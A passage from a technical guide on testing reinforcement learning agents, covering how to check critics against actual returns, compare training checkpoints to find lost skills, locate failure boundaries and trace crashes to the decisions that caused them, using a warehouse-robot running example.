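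Applying DisQ to random starts clearly raised the failure rate in 10 of 16 combinations of task and training method, lowered it in one and made no clear difference in five. The largest increase was from 5.0% to 11.4%, and the decrease was from 5.0% to 3.4%. For fully trained agents, the largest gain with DisQ came from combining it with a genetic search, which raised the odds of failure to 6.80 times those in random testing. But the genetic search alone reached 7.09 times on the same agents, so disagreement doesn't explain that gain.

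In a game with a knight and a wizard, 63% to 85% of failures never had a large gap between the agents' predicted returns at any step. In one failure that DisQ did select, two agents predicted returns of about −40, 4.5 apart, and the episode returned −83. Discounting may explain part of the shortfall, since Q-values include it and the episode's total reward doesn't. Any optimism the agents shared would not have shown up as disagreement.

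### How well critics rank failures

Recent critics often separate successes from failures well, but much of that ability can come from recognising difficult tasks. The usual measure of this separation is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimated value than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for a random ranking.

Fan and colleagues' critic averaged five small networks that read the simulator's exact state. On 15,000 episodes, its AUC was 0.970 overall and 0.904 among episodes from the same start. Before the robot had grasped anything, the same-start AUC was 0.773. It rose to 0.862 when the critic also received counts of the policy's own actions, such as failed calls. Fan and colleagues left these counts out because they partly tracked elapsed time, so a low value could just mean that an episode had run long.

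Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, found a larger difference for a language model trained on mathematics problems. After the first 256 tokens (pieces of text) of an answer, the critic's AUC was 0.958 across all problems but close to 0.5 among attempts at the same problem. After 4,096 tokens, the AUC among attempts at the same problem rose to 0.84. Early in an episode, a tester can use such a critic to choose difficult starting points, but not to identify which attempt is going wrong.

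Comparing actions is harder still. Gao and colleagues trained a language model on household tasks in a text-based simulator and estimated the success rate of different actions from the same state by running three continuations of each. Their critic ordered 57% of 195 action pairs correctly. Accuracy was 53% for the half of pairs whose critic values were closest and 71% for the quarter whose values were furthest apart. Some apparent mistakes may be noise, because three continuations give only a rough estimate. Even so, executing the action whose real next state had the highest estimated value raised success to 70.4%, compared with 56.9% for a majority vote among the policy's suggestions.

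A critic's reliability also depends on how it was trained. *RankQ* (2026) compared critics on a robot cube-stacking task, and the one trained with TD updates alone was the worst at ranking successful actions above poorer ones. *Zero Collapse* (2026) examined a critic in a simulated auction shortly before its policy collapsed. Bidding just enough to win earned higher actual returns than bidding too little, but the critic ranked them the other way round. This was one checkpoint of one run, but it shows that a critic can be most misleading when the policy is getting worse.

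### Testing a critic against actual returns

1. Find out exactly what the critic predicts. Use the same discount, reward scaling and time limit to calculate returns from new rollouts, and include any exploration noise or bonus rewards that its training assumed.
2. Choose states from the final policy's rollouts, some early in the episode and some late, with low, middling and high predicted values. Add states from every rare kind of start.
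3. Run the policy several times from each state. With 20 runs and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points. To check the average error for a kind of start, it is better to use many states with a few runs each.
4. Calculate the average error separately for each kind of start. If the warehouse critic rates ramps at 0.99, its error there is 0.49, but ramps add only 0.0005 to the average over all starts. Twenty ramp runs would produce about 10 failures where the critic predicts 0.2.
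5. Check the ranking within each kind of start, and compare it with simple rankings such as elapsed time or distance to the goal. In success-or-failure tasks, *Privy to the Foil* (2026) proves that a critic can have a lower mean squared error than a constant guess only if its average value is higher for successes than for failures. That is a minimum requirement. With the warehouse's failure rate of 0.16%, a constant guess already has a mean squared error of only 0.0016.
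6. To use action gaps, restore the same state, force each action once and let the policy continue. Find out how large a gap has to be before the critic usually gets the order right.
7. Choose any cut-off on one half of the states and check it on the other. Repeat this for every new critic. Across nine checkpoints of Li and colleagues' critic, the best cut-off ranged from 0.462 to 1.082, even though the values were meant to be probabilities.
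8. If the critic fails, train a new one on labelled rollouts of the final policy. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, did this for robots that follow written instructions. On tasks missing from the training data, the AUC of predictors trained with TD updates ranged from 0.51 to 0.85, so a new critic needs the same tests.

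## Comparing checkpoints to find lost skills and better actions

A checkpoint is a complete policy, so a tester can run it to check whether another action would have been better, which a critic can only estimate. If an old checkpoint does better than the final policy from some state, the final policy is suboptimal there, even if nobody knows the optimal policy. The same comparison shows which skills the agent lost during training.

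### Why one better policy is enough

Since no policy's value exceeds V*, checkpoints π₁ to πₙ give a lower bound on the gap of the final policy π:

V*(s) − Vπ(s) ≥ the largest of Vπᵢ(s) − Vπ(s).

The checkpoint can be much worse overall than the final policy and still be useful. For example, the halfway warehouse policy is much worse overall, but comparing the final policy with it shows that the final policy's gap on ramps is at least 0.49.

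An upper bound on V* limits how large the gap can be. In a task that earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, no policy has a value above 1, so the gap on ramps is at most 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. Combined with the lower bound, this puts the gap between 0.49 and 0.50. In corners, where the halfway policy is worse, the gap could be from 0 to 0.10.

Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, call a state a bug if the tested policy's value there is worse than the optimal value, V*. They prove that upper and lower bounds on V* can confirm a bug only if the lower bound is already better than the tested policy's value. Comparing the state with a second state doesn't remove this requirement. A tester who relies on such bounds therefore has to find behavior that does better than the tested policy.

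A state can be a bug even if the mistake happens elsewhere. If a robot in an aisle drives correctly towards a ramp and then falls off it, the aisle state is a bug too. In an example from Steinmetz and colleagues, each of two states has one action that reaches the goal and one that leads to the other state. A policy that always moves to the other state never reaches the goal, yet each move is harmless by itself because the policy could still go to the goal on the next step.

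### Test oracles

A test oracle is a procedure for deciding whether a test has found a bug. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* notes that deciding this exactly is as hard as optimal planning, so practical oracles confirm some bugs and miss others.

Steinmetz and colleagues worked on planning puzzles such as stacking blocks, where each action has only one possible outcome and a single run gives a policy's exact value. One oracle tries sequences of up to two actions, then lets the policy continue, and reports a bug if any of these runs beats the policy's own. Another gives the policy's plan to a program that looks for a better one. If every action can be undone, the goal always stays within reach, so any failure to reach it is a bug and no oracle is needed to confirm it.

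That last rule produced a complete list of avoidable failures for six kinds of puzzle. The two-action search confirmed between 20% and 98% of them, depending on the puzzle. It used only the tested policy with a different opening. A tester with checkpoints can do something similar by letting an old version act for a few steps and then handing control to the final one. The combination is also a policy, so its value is a lower bound on the optimal value, and it may outperform both versions.

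The other main kind of oracle compares how the agent performs in a state and in an easier version of that state. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) introduced this oracle and tested it on three simulated games. In the driving game, removing a car from the road makes a state easier. If the agent crashes more often with the car removed, the easier state counts as a bug.

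In this game they could also compute the exact number of bugs, which averaged 589, compared with the 553 their oracle reported. In a moon-landing game, a search showed that at least half of the failures on their test states were unavoidable, so counting every failure as the policy's fault would have included many crashes that no policy could prevent.

### Why training loses skills

A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so an update that improves steering in aisles also changes what the robot does on ramps, possibly for the worse. Researchers call this interference.

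Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how fast such changes happen. The agents they studied play Atari games by estimating the value of each action and choosing the one with the highest estimate. A single update changed the chosen action in about 10% of states. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, the median guess was 1,000. In Pong, each update still changed the action in about 5% of states late in training, when the agent's play was arguably optimal.

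They attribute this churn to noisy updates combined with a network in which every update can affect every state. Keeping the training data fixed made little difference, but churn fell sharply when they trained a linear function instead of a deep network. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how churn in the value network and churn in the policy affect each other and bias later updates.

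Churn could explain why rare skills are easy to lose. If an update makes the robot worse in aisles, the next few episodes will reveal the problem and training can correct it. A ramp start comes up only once in 1,000 episodes, so a harmful change there can last much longer. This explanation is partly conjecture, because Schaul and colleagues measured changes in actions and did not track lost skills. Their evidence for agents that train a separate policy network is also preliminary.

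Because of churn, the last checkpoint may have a weakness that the one before it didn't. Before calling a skill lost, a tester should check several checkpoints from the end of training. If they alternate between success and failure, the policy is unstable in that state, and a slightly earlier checkpoint may be good enough to ship.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, describe another cause of skill loss in language models. They trained a model on mathematics problems for 20 passes through the data. Between the 5th and 20th pass, its average success rate on two harder benchmarks barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, but the share of problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

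Their explanation is that most updates went to problems the model could already solve. These updates made the solutions it already produced most often more likely and others less likely. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, the model solved a larger share of problems within 256 attempts than the original model did on difficult benchmarks.

### How much do models lose?

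Most of the recent measurements come from language models, because a set of questions is easy to rerun on every checkpoint. The largest figures are partly due to luck.

In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) saved eight checkpoints from each training run and took one answer per question from each checkpoint. The share of questions that an earlier checkpoint got right but the final one got wrong ranged from 6.4% to 56.1%, depending on the model, training method and benchmark.

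The highest figures came from GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. A model that guessed at random at all eight checkpoints would get 90% of the questions right at least once and 25% right at the end, a loss of 65%. On MATH-500, where lucky guesses are harder, the three reinforcement learning runs lost 6.4%, 15.8% and 17.4%. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) corrects for guessing and concludes that forgetting depends on the method and scale of post-training.

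*Agentic-OPD* (Bian, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 checkpoints of a small language model that learned to answer questions with a search tool. The final checkpoint solved 2,808 validation tasks, while 4,553 were solved by at least three checkpoints. The final checkpoint therefore failed at least 1,745 tasks that three or more earlier checkpoints had solved.

Requiring three successes out of 100 checkpoints reduces the effect of luck, but a task can still meet that threshold by chance. If every checkpoint had a 5% chance of solving a task, independently of the others, there would be an 88% chance that at least three solved it. The final checkpoint would usually fail such a task without having lost any skill.

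*Arctic-SWE* (2026) has a better design. It tested the same coding tasks at steps 350 and 500, with four attempts at each task. Training had stopped using these tasks before step 350. Between the two tests, the average reward fell by about 0.10 and the share of tasks solved on all four attempts fell from about 0.87 to 0.70. The team's usual training statistic covered only tasks still in use, so it could not show the loss.

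Some of the decline was in output format. On one set of tasks, the number of attempts that ended in a format error or ran too long rose from 3 to 28 out of 1,200. Each of these attempts receives a reward of −1. If a solved task receives 1, the extra 25 can account for a drop of at most about 0.04 in average reward.

Training doesn't always cause such losses. *AuXSpec* (2026) compares two versions of a model that writes program specifications, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, with up to 256 attempts per problem. The later version solved 33 problems that the earlier one didn't, and failed on only one that the earlier one solved.

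### Running the comparison

1. Choose the states. Include the final policy's failures, logged configurations that earlier versions passed, and examples of every rare kind of start. Random walks from known states can supply more. Steinmetz and colleagues biased theirs towards states from which the policy needed many steps to finish, and in the block-stacking puzzle the share of test states with an avoidable failure rose from 8.5% to 64.4%.
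2. Choose checkpoints from across training. The second-best checkpoint often has much the same weaknesses as the best. In one of Bian and colleagues' runs, the strongest old checkpoint, from step 490, solved 57 of the questions that the improved final model still failed. A weaker one from step 250 solved 78.
3. Restore each state exactly, along with whatever else each policy needs. If the training code rescales observations using running averages, each checkpoint needs the averages from its own time. A policy with memory also needs the earlier observations from the episode.
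4. Run both policies several times from each state, with the same failure criterion and time limit and without exploration noise.
5. Select the states where the old checkpoint did clearly better. Run both policies again from those states with new random seeds, and use only the new runs to decide which differences are real and how large they are.

Using the same seeds for both policies can reduce noise, but one seed is weak evidence. Suppose the robot passes to the left of a shelf, and with this seed a box falls on that side. A checkpoint that went right would succeed with this seed, even if boxes fall on the right more often. Eniser, Gros and colleagues use the term "seed-bug" for a failure that another policy could have avoided under the same seed. In the moon-landing game, 98% of the seed-bugs they checked also counted as bugs over repeated runs, but this may not hold in other environments.

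### Why the second set of runs matters

Suppose a tester compares two policies from 1,000 states where they are equally good. A statistical test at the 5% level will wrongly show a difference in about 50 of them. Comparing against ten old checkpoints makes this worse, because each state then has ten chances to produce a false finding.

The selected runs also exaggerate the difference between the policies. If both policies fail 10% of the time from a state, that state might be selected because the old policy failed in 0 of 20 runs and the final policy failed in 5 of 20. The measured difference would be 0.25 even though the true difference is 0.

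If 20 ramp starts are added to the 1,000 harmless states, a first round with 20 runs per policy would select nearly all the ramp starts and up to 50 harmless states, so most of the 70 or so candidates would be false. The tester can then run each policy 40 more times from each candidate and divide the 5% significance level by 70, which gives a threshold of about 0.07%. The expected number of false findings falls to about 0.04, and nearly every ramp start still passes. The first round takes 40,800 runs and the second only about 5,600. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) similarly uses new attempts to retest the problems that only one of two models had solved.

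Test oracles can have the same problem. Eniser, Gros and colleagues estimated each failure rate from 50 runs and compared a state with up to 500 harder versions of it. If any harder version had a lower estimate, they reported a bug. Suppose the tested policy fails from a state 10% of the time, and no policy can do better. It fails in 5 of its 50 runs, and its true failure rate from every harder version is 20%. Each harder version still has about a 2% chance of showing four failures or fewer, so over 500 comparisons a false report is almost certain. Their total in the driving game was close to the exact total, but the two methods may have reported different states.

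### The ramps in numbers

A predictor trained on the halfway policy's failures would steer tests away from ramps, because that policy rarely fails there. Comparing the halfway and final policies directly makes use of that success. In 20 rollouts per policy from ramp starts, the expected number of failures is 0.2 for the halfway policy and 10 for the final one. If the result is 0 and 10, luck is a poor explanation, because with equally good policies, all ten failures would fall on the final one only about once in 4,600 times.

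Showing how large the gap is takes more runs. Each lower bound in the table uses the highest plausible failure rate for the halfway policy and the lowest plausible failure rate for the final policy.

| Runs per policy | Typical failures, halfway policy | Typical failures, final policy | Lower bound on the gap, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1 | 50 | 0.34 |
| 500 | 5 | 250 | 0.43 |

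Twenty runs are enough to show that the policy has lost a skill. A hundred would show that the loss is large, and more runs add little unless the tester needs an exact figure.

The runs should come from many different ramp starts, because the final policy might handle gentle ramps but fail on steep ones. Twenty runs from a single start show only what happens from that start.

### Different actions and shared blind spots

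Comparing the actions of two checkpoints takes much less compute than running them in the environment, since a tester only has to feed both the same logged observations. But different actions don't show that either policy is worse, so disagreement is at most a way to choose states for rollouts. For example, a robot that has to go one square up and one square left can make those moves in either order. Schaul and colleagues call the set of policies that have the same value everywhere a null space, and the continuing changes in Pong suggest that it can be large.

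Agreement between two policies is also weak evidence, because they can take the same action in an aisle and then act differently on the ramp at the end of it. A state where they agree may still be a bug.

Comparing checkpoints can't reveal a skill that none of them ever had, even with full rollouts. The checkpoints all learned from the same environment and rewards, usually with the same network design. If the warehouse simulator never had a wet floor, perhaps none of them can drive on one. Every comparison would then give a lower bound of zero, even if the real gap was large. The tester needs to compare the policy with something else, such as a planning program, a person with a remote control or an agent trained specifically on the suspect states. Easier versions of a state can help too, but only if the policy succeeds on at least one harder version.

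### Retraining from the bugs

Once a tester has found bug states, the obvious repair is to start some training episodes from them. Eniser and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study. Before training, they created a pool of 500 or 1,000 pairs of states, with an easier and a harder version in each pair. After every 2% of training, they ran the current policy on the pairs and added any bugs to a collection.

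Each new episode then started from the collection with probability

p = α(1 − Δ),

where Δ is the average change in reward from one recent episode to the next, as a share of the highest reward. When rewards were unstable, the agent therefore practised more from its normal starts. They set α to 0.5 in five of the six tasks, so at most half of the episodes began from a bug. A state that several rounds of testing had flagged appeared in the collection several times and came up more often.

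The oracle reported a bug only if the policy earned less on the easier version in every one of N paired runs. If the two versions were equally hard and ties never occurred, the chance of a false report would be 1 in 2ᴺ. Testing 1,000 such pairs of versions would then produce about 31 false reports per round for N = 5, and about one for N = 10. The rule also misses real bugs. If the policy does worse on the easier version 80% of the time, ten paired runs detect the bug only about 11% of the time.

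They trained five agents with each method on every task and compared policies that earned similar rewards. Retraining clearly reduced bugs in the moon-landing task and one driving task. The improvement was mild in two grid-world tasks, and results were mixed in a second driving task and a walking-robot task. High-reward policies also became slightly less common. They counted bugs on the same pool that supplied the new starting states, so part of the improvement may not extend to other states.

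Retraining a policy on bugs can itself cause forgetting. Eniser and colleagues suggest that in harder tasks, the policy quickly forgot how to act from its normal starting states and then had to relearn this. If there were only a few bugs, it could overfit to them.

Old checkpoints can also act as teachers. Bian and colleagues trained the best checkpoint to imitate older ones, but only on its own failed attempts at problems where the older checkpoint had a higher success rate. This raised average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks by 2.6 to 7.4 percentage points across three models. Most of the gain disappeared when they removed the restrictions on attempts and problems. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a coding agent that learned from successful attempts by itself and its earlier versions, and improved by 0.8 percentage points on a standard benchmark.

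A model's average score can rise even when it starts failing on tasks it used to solve. Bian and colleagues tested one of their improved models on 2,000 validation questions and found that it solved 60 it used to fail but failed 45 it used to solve. A team that fixes a policy's failures on ramps should therefore also test the old and new policies on aisles and corners before shipping the new one.

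## From failing cases to the boundary and cause of a region

Suppose the warehouse robot tipped over on a 10° ramp while carrying a 16 kg load. The failure could be typical of all ramps, of steep ramps, of heavy loads, or only of this combination of slope and load. An engineer who wants to repair the policy, or an operator who wants to avoid the failures, needs to know how far they extend and what causes them.

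### Finding the boundary

The tester first repeats the case with new random seeds. If 10 of 20 runs fail, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is about 27% to 73%. That is enough to place the case in a risk region with a threshold of 5% or 20%.

Next, the tester changes one factor and holds the others fixed. *WorldFailBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that simulate robots, similarly measures failure boundaries as the change in success rate between nearby conditions that differ in position, orientation or size.

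To find the shape of the boundary, the tester also has to vary factors together. Suppose the robot tips over whenever the slope in degrees times the load in kilograms exceeds 80. Varying one factor at a time would show that the robot fails with the 16 kg load only on slopes above 5°, and on the 10° slope only with loads above 8 kg. Describing the region as slopes above 5° with loads above 8 kg would then include safe cases, such as a 6° slope with a 9 kg load (54), and leave out failures, such as a 14° slope with a 7 kg load (98).

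Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, did this for a simulated robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. A hand-written script controlled the arm, but the method works for any controller because it needs only the outcome of each run. Kim ran 10,000 tests spread over eight factors, such as friction, mass and the number of obstacles. Kim then divided the range of each continuous factor into ten bins, picked out the bins with success rates between 30% and 70%, and ran another 10,000 tests there. A model fitted to the results put the boundary at a friction of

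(1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m),

where m is the object's mass in kilograms. The arm needs a friction of 0.56 for an even chance with a 0.5 kg object, and 0.82 with a 1 kg object. Above about 1.4 kg, the formula requires more friction than any test included. The model is only a rough guide, with an AUC of 0.78.

Kim's boundary is at a 50% chance of success, so a start that fails 30% of the time is on the safe side. A tester with a threshold of 5% should add runs where the failure rate is near 5%. Each bin also averages over all the other factors, which can hide a region that depends on a combination of factors. If heavy loads cause failures only on steep ramps, the average failure rate for heavy loads may look low.

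It helps to group failures by kind before fitting a boundary, because a single boundary for all kinds may describe none of them well. Of the arm's failures over both rounds, 38% were timeouts, 27% dropped objects, 20% collisions and 15% missed grasps. Friction is an obvious factor in dropped objects, but a less obvious one in collisions.

Some failures have no region around them. Lin and colleagues found that their agents' failures included both solid blocks and isolated points. If a tester finds no failing neighbours, it is better to report the case alone than to draw a region around it.

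### Rules for faulty episodes

Describing what failing episodes have in common is harder when each one passes through hundreds of states. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, a tool that searches for faulty episodes and then extracts rules from them. The researchers tested it on two standard tasks. In Cart-Pole, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and an episode was faulty if the cart ran off its track. In Mountain Car, a weak car has to gather speed to climb out of a valley, and an episode was faulty if the car crossed the left edge.

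STARLA groups states by the agent's Q-values. Two states are in the same group if, for every action, Q/d rounds up to the same whole number, where d is the width of the groups. With d = 1, a state with Q-values of 41.2 and 39.7 is in the same group as one with 41.9 and 39.1, but not as one with 42.3 and 39.7.

Each episode becomes an unordered list of the groups it visited. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learns from these lists to predict which episodes are faulty. For Cart-Pole, the data came from 1,500 runs of the final agent and 611 training episodes. Zolfagharian and colleagues sampled the training episodes with probability proportional to their position in the log, so later ones were more likely to be included.

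Accuracy depended heavily on the width of the groups, d. In Cart-Pole, d = 0.005 produced 195,073 groups and an accuracy of 63%, about the same as calling every episode a pass. With d = 1, there were 1,035 groups and accuracy was 97%. With d = 100, there were only four groups and accuracy fell to 77%.

The search then works as follows.

1. Run the agent from random starts to create a population of episodes.
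2. Find two episodes that pass through the same group of states, and swap everything that follows.
3. Occasionally change a state slightly, for example by tilting the pole, and let the agent continue from there in the simulator.
4. Favour episodes with a low reward, a high predicted chance of a fault, or little difference between the agent's preferred action and its second choice.
5. After at most ten generations, run the best episodes in the simulator to see which faults are real.

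In Cart-Pole, 44% of the episodes that STARLA ran were faulty, compared with 33% in random testing. In Mountain Car, the figures were 16% and 13%. STARLA found about a third more faults in Cart-Pole and a fifth more in Mountain Car. Counting the 1,500 random runs in the starting population towards the budget reduced these gains to 25% and 11%. Faults were common in both tasks because the rewards did little to discourage them, so these results are weak evidence about policies that rarely fail.

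Some of the faults may not occur in normal use, because Zolfagharian and colleagues replaced the agent's observation with the planned state whenever the agent departed from a planned episode during the final check. They argue that the two states were usually similar and that real sensors are noisy too. But a tester looking for failures of the policy itself should rerun each episode without these replacements.

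To describe the faults, they trained decision trees on equal numbers of faulty episodes from the search and passing episodes from random runs. Median precision and recall were both about 99% in Cart-Pole, and 96% and 93% in Mountain Car. Each path through a tree is a rule. One Cart-Pole rule classifies an episode as faulty if it visits groups 12 and 23 but never group 5. To interpret this rule, they looked up the physical states in each group. In groups 12 and 23, the cart was near the right edge and the pole leaned strongly to the right. In group 5, the cart was further from the edge and the pole leaned less, so the agent could still recover.

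These rules would be much less precise in use, because half of the test episodes were faulty. For a policy that fails 0.16% of the time, like the warehouse robot, only 11% of the episodes flagged by a rule with the same recall and false-alarm rate as in Cart-Pole would be faulty. The trees may also have learned to distinguish searched episodes from random ones, since all the faulty episodes came from the search and all the passing ones from random runs.

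Grouping by Q-values also carries over any errors in those values. If the critic still assigned ramps a value of 0.99, they would fall in the same group as aisles unless the groups were very narrow.

If the agent made a mistake, it did so before reaching the state that the Cart-Pole rule describes. Zolfagharian and colleagues explain that once the pole leans that far, the agent has no choice but to push the cart towards the edge. The rule could still serve as a warning.

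### States where escape is still possible

In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler and colleagues (2022) looked for boundary states. They call a state bad if every policy fails from it with probability 1. A boundary state is not bad, but at least one action from it can lead to a bad state. In the icy column, s2 is a boundary state because moving up leads to the ice.

They applied this to the video game Super Mario Bros. A search program tries actions one after another, backs up whenever Mario dies, and continues until it completes the level. If it had to abandon a branch from a state on the winning path, that state is a boundary state. The same action can have different outcomes, so the program repeats each one

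log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

times to have a chance c of seeing an outcome with probability p. For p = 0.1 and c = 90%, this gives 22 repetitions.

Tappler and colleagues then replayed the program's actions up to each boundary state and let the trained agent play the next 40 steps, ten times per state. The agent with the largest choice of moves died in about 38% of these tests, compared with 10% for an agent that could only run and jump to the right. Tests that started slightly before or after a boundary state found failures that the tests at the exact state had missed.

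The search program chose the route, so these are not failure rates in normal play. The boundary is also approximate. The search used only two moves, both to the right, so it could treat a state as bad even if Mario could survive by moving left.

An exact set of boundary states would depend only on the game, so it would be the same for every agent. A policy's risk region can begin much earlier, because a policy that reliably walks towards a pit already has a high chance of failure when it is still far from the edge.

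### Where a failure appears and where it was caused

A log usually records a failure later than the mistake that caused it. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses an earlier point, the onset. For a robot arm, the onset is the last time the hand lost its grip or the time by which 90% of successful attempts would have completed a stage that this attempt never completes, whichever is earlier. A lost grip may itself result from an earlier mistake. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) defines the critical error as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have led to success if the rest of the episode had then gone correctly.

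Before looking for a mistake by the policy, a tester should check that the robot carried out the actions the policy chose. *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) studies failures in which the robot did not carry them out. If a wheel sticks, the robot may crash even though the policy chose well, so the log should include the robot's measured movements as well as the chosen actions.

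One inexpensive way to look for a cause is to count which states appear mostly in failed episodes. Programmers use this method, spectrum-based fault localisation, to find faulty lines of code. A common score, called Ochiai, is

failures that visited the state / √(all failures × all visits),

where each episode counts as at most one visit. Suppose 20 of 100 warehouse episodes end in a crash at the same shelf, and those 20 episodes and five successful ones pass through a narrow junction. The junction scores 20/√(20 × 25) ≈ 0.89. The spot where the robot hits the shelf appears in all 20 failures and no successes, so it scores 1. The crash site comes first even if the robot made its mistake at the junction.

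Morán, Bertolino and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Localization for Reinforcement Learning*, applied a related score to groups of states and called the method SBFL4RL. They added a fault to each of two tasks by giving one of 20 groups a reward of −25, then trained 30 agents on each task. They ran each agent for 100 episodes and treated the half with the lowest returns as failures. The faulty group ranked near the top in both tasks, but so did its neighbours, which agents often pass through just before or after it.

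This fault was probably easier to find than a bad decision would be, because entering the faulty group directly lowered an episode's return, whatever the agent did there. Each normal step in the CartPole task earns 1, but some returns were as low as −68, so the penalty must also have applied during testing.

Counting how often failing episodes visit a state cannot show whether the state causes the failure or the episodes just happen to pass through it. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2021) therefore replace the policy's action in randomly chosen states with a default, such as repeating the previous action, and record whether the episode still succeeds. They then rank states by how much the policy's decision there seems to matter.

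The ranking was tested by keeping the policy's decisions only in the highest-ranked states and using the default everywhere else. In CartPole, this recovered 90% of the original reward while using the policy for 22% of steps, compared with 69% of steps for a random ranking. In six of 23 Atari games, the method never recovered 90% of the original reward.

A high rank means the policy's action is better than the default, so the top of the list shows where the policy acts well. When Pouget and colleagues compared a good and a poor CartPole policy, the two chose the same action in 80% of the top tenth of states and differed mostly in lower-ranked ones. To find mistakes, a tester should instead look for states where replacing the policy's action makes failure less likely.

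*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) estimates the importance of each step without changing any actions. It trains a model to predict the final reward from a whole episode, then measures how much each step contributes to the prediction. Forcing random actions at 30 steps it identified as important lowered a Pong agent's win rate by 65 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 points for steps chosen by four other methods.

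Using EDGE to repair losses worked less well. Guo and colleagues replayed each lost game ten times with random actions at five important steps, and stored the actions that led to a win. Adding these to the policy raised win rates by only 1 to 3 points in three games. One reason may be that, in a lost game of Pong, EDGE marks the last few steps, when the agent misses the ball, but by then the paddle is already out of position.

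### Choosing how far back to restart

A more direct test is to restore an earlier state and try something else. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPlay*, use recorded critic values to decide how far back to go. Most failures of their simulated driving policy were timeouts, in which a car kept waiting for a gap in traffic. They look at saved states from 5 to 60 decisions before the failure and calculate the threshold

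V_max − ρ(V_max − V_f),

where V_max is the highest value in that period, V_f is the value at the failure and ρ is 0.5. If the value fell from 0.8 to 0.2, the threshold is 0.5. They restart from the last saved state that meets it.

Their policy receives its driving style as an input, so they could retry each task in five styles, from cautious to aggressive. All the retries used the same random draws. A retry counted as a success only if the car completed its task and no other vehicle had a new or earlier accident. About 41% of the restarts produced a successful retry, and 88% of the selected retries succeeded again with new random draws.

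Wei and colleagues then trained the policy to imitate the successful retries. On 1,000 scenes with a lot of interaction between vehicles, the new policy completed 46% of the tasks on which the original had timed out. The same amount of ordinary training fixed 5% of them. The table shows how the overall score depended on the restart point and the driving style.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.7 |
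| Restart 10 decisions before the failure | 62.8 |
| Restart 30 decisions before | 65.2 |
| Restart 50 decisions before | 64.6 |
| Critic chooses the restart, same driving style | 59.8 |
| Critic chooses the restart, five driving styles | 66.6 |

Letting the critic choose the restart point improved on the best fixed distance by only 1.4 points, while trying other driving styles added 6.8. A tester with an unreliable critic could therefore try a few fixed distances instead. A successful retry shows that the car could still have avoided the failure from that point, but not which decision caused it, because a new driving style can change every later action.

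### A crash at step 50

To isolate the effect of one decision, the tester has to change only that decision. Suppose the warehouse robot hits a shelf at step 50, and the simulator saved its state at every step. The tester restores six of these states and runs 50 continuations from each in three ways. In the first column of the table, the policy continues unchanged. In the second column, the tester forces one different action and then returns control to the policy. To get the rates for this column, the tester tries every alternative action and reruns the best one with new seeds. In the third column, a planning program controls the robot for the rest of the episode.

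| Restart just before step | Policy continues | One action changed | Planner takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 88% fail | 86% fail | 6% fail |
| 40 | 90% | 86% | 6% |
| 42 | 92% | 8% | 6% |
| 43 | 94% | 92% | 30% |
| 46 | 98% | 96% | 90% |
| 49 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The policy's own failure rate rises slowly because the robot turns left at step 42 in nearly every run. Changing the action at step 40 doesn't help, since the robot still turns left two steps later. At step 42, driving straight reduces the failure rate from 92% to 8%, a difference of 84 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 73 to 95), so the left turn determined the outcome. One step later, no single action is enough to prevent failure, though the planner still avoids failure in 70% of the runs by backing out.

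If the policy had turned left in only half of the runs, its own failure rate would have been about 51% before step 42 and 94% after the turn. The jump would then have been visible without forcing any actions.

The tester can save runs by starting with the planner, whose failure rate normally rises as the crash gets closer. Repeatedly halving a 50-step range locates this rise in about six restarts. The tester can then change single actions at and before that point.

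Sometimes no single action causes the failure. *SPHINX* (2026) describes driving failures in which a car steers left in one frame and right in the next until it hits an obstacle. In such cases, the tester has to replace several actions in a row.

### Stating the rule and checking it

Explaining one crash accounts for only that case. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a method for diagnosing the failures of AI agents, records the wrong action, where in the task it happened, the condition that triggered it and a correction. For example, the robot might have turned left at a junction because the gap on the left was too narrow, when it should have driven straight on. The method then creates new tasks that keep the trigger but change the context, and tests whether the error recurs. The tester should also widen the gap while keeping the aisle and load the same. If the robot still crashes, the narrow gap is not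 the trigger.

*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) extracts rules about which actions the policy chooses or avoids, uses symmetries to extend them to similar situations, and then tests the rules by making the agent follow them. If the robot avoids narrow gaps on the right but not on the left, a tester could mirror the rule so that the robot avoids both, and see whether it crashes less often.

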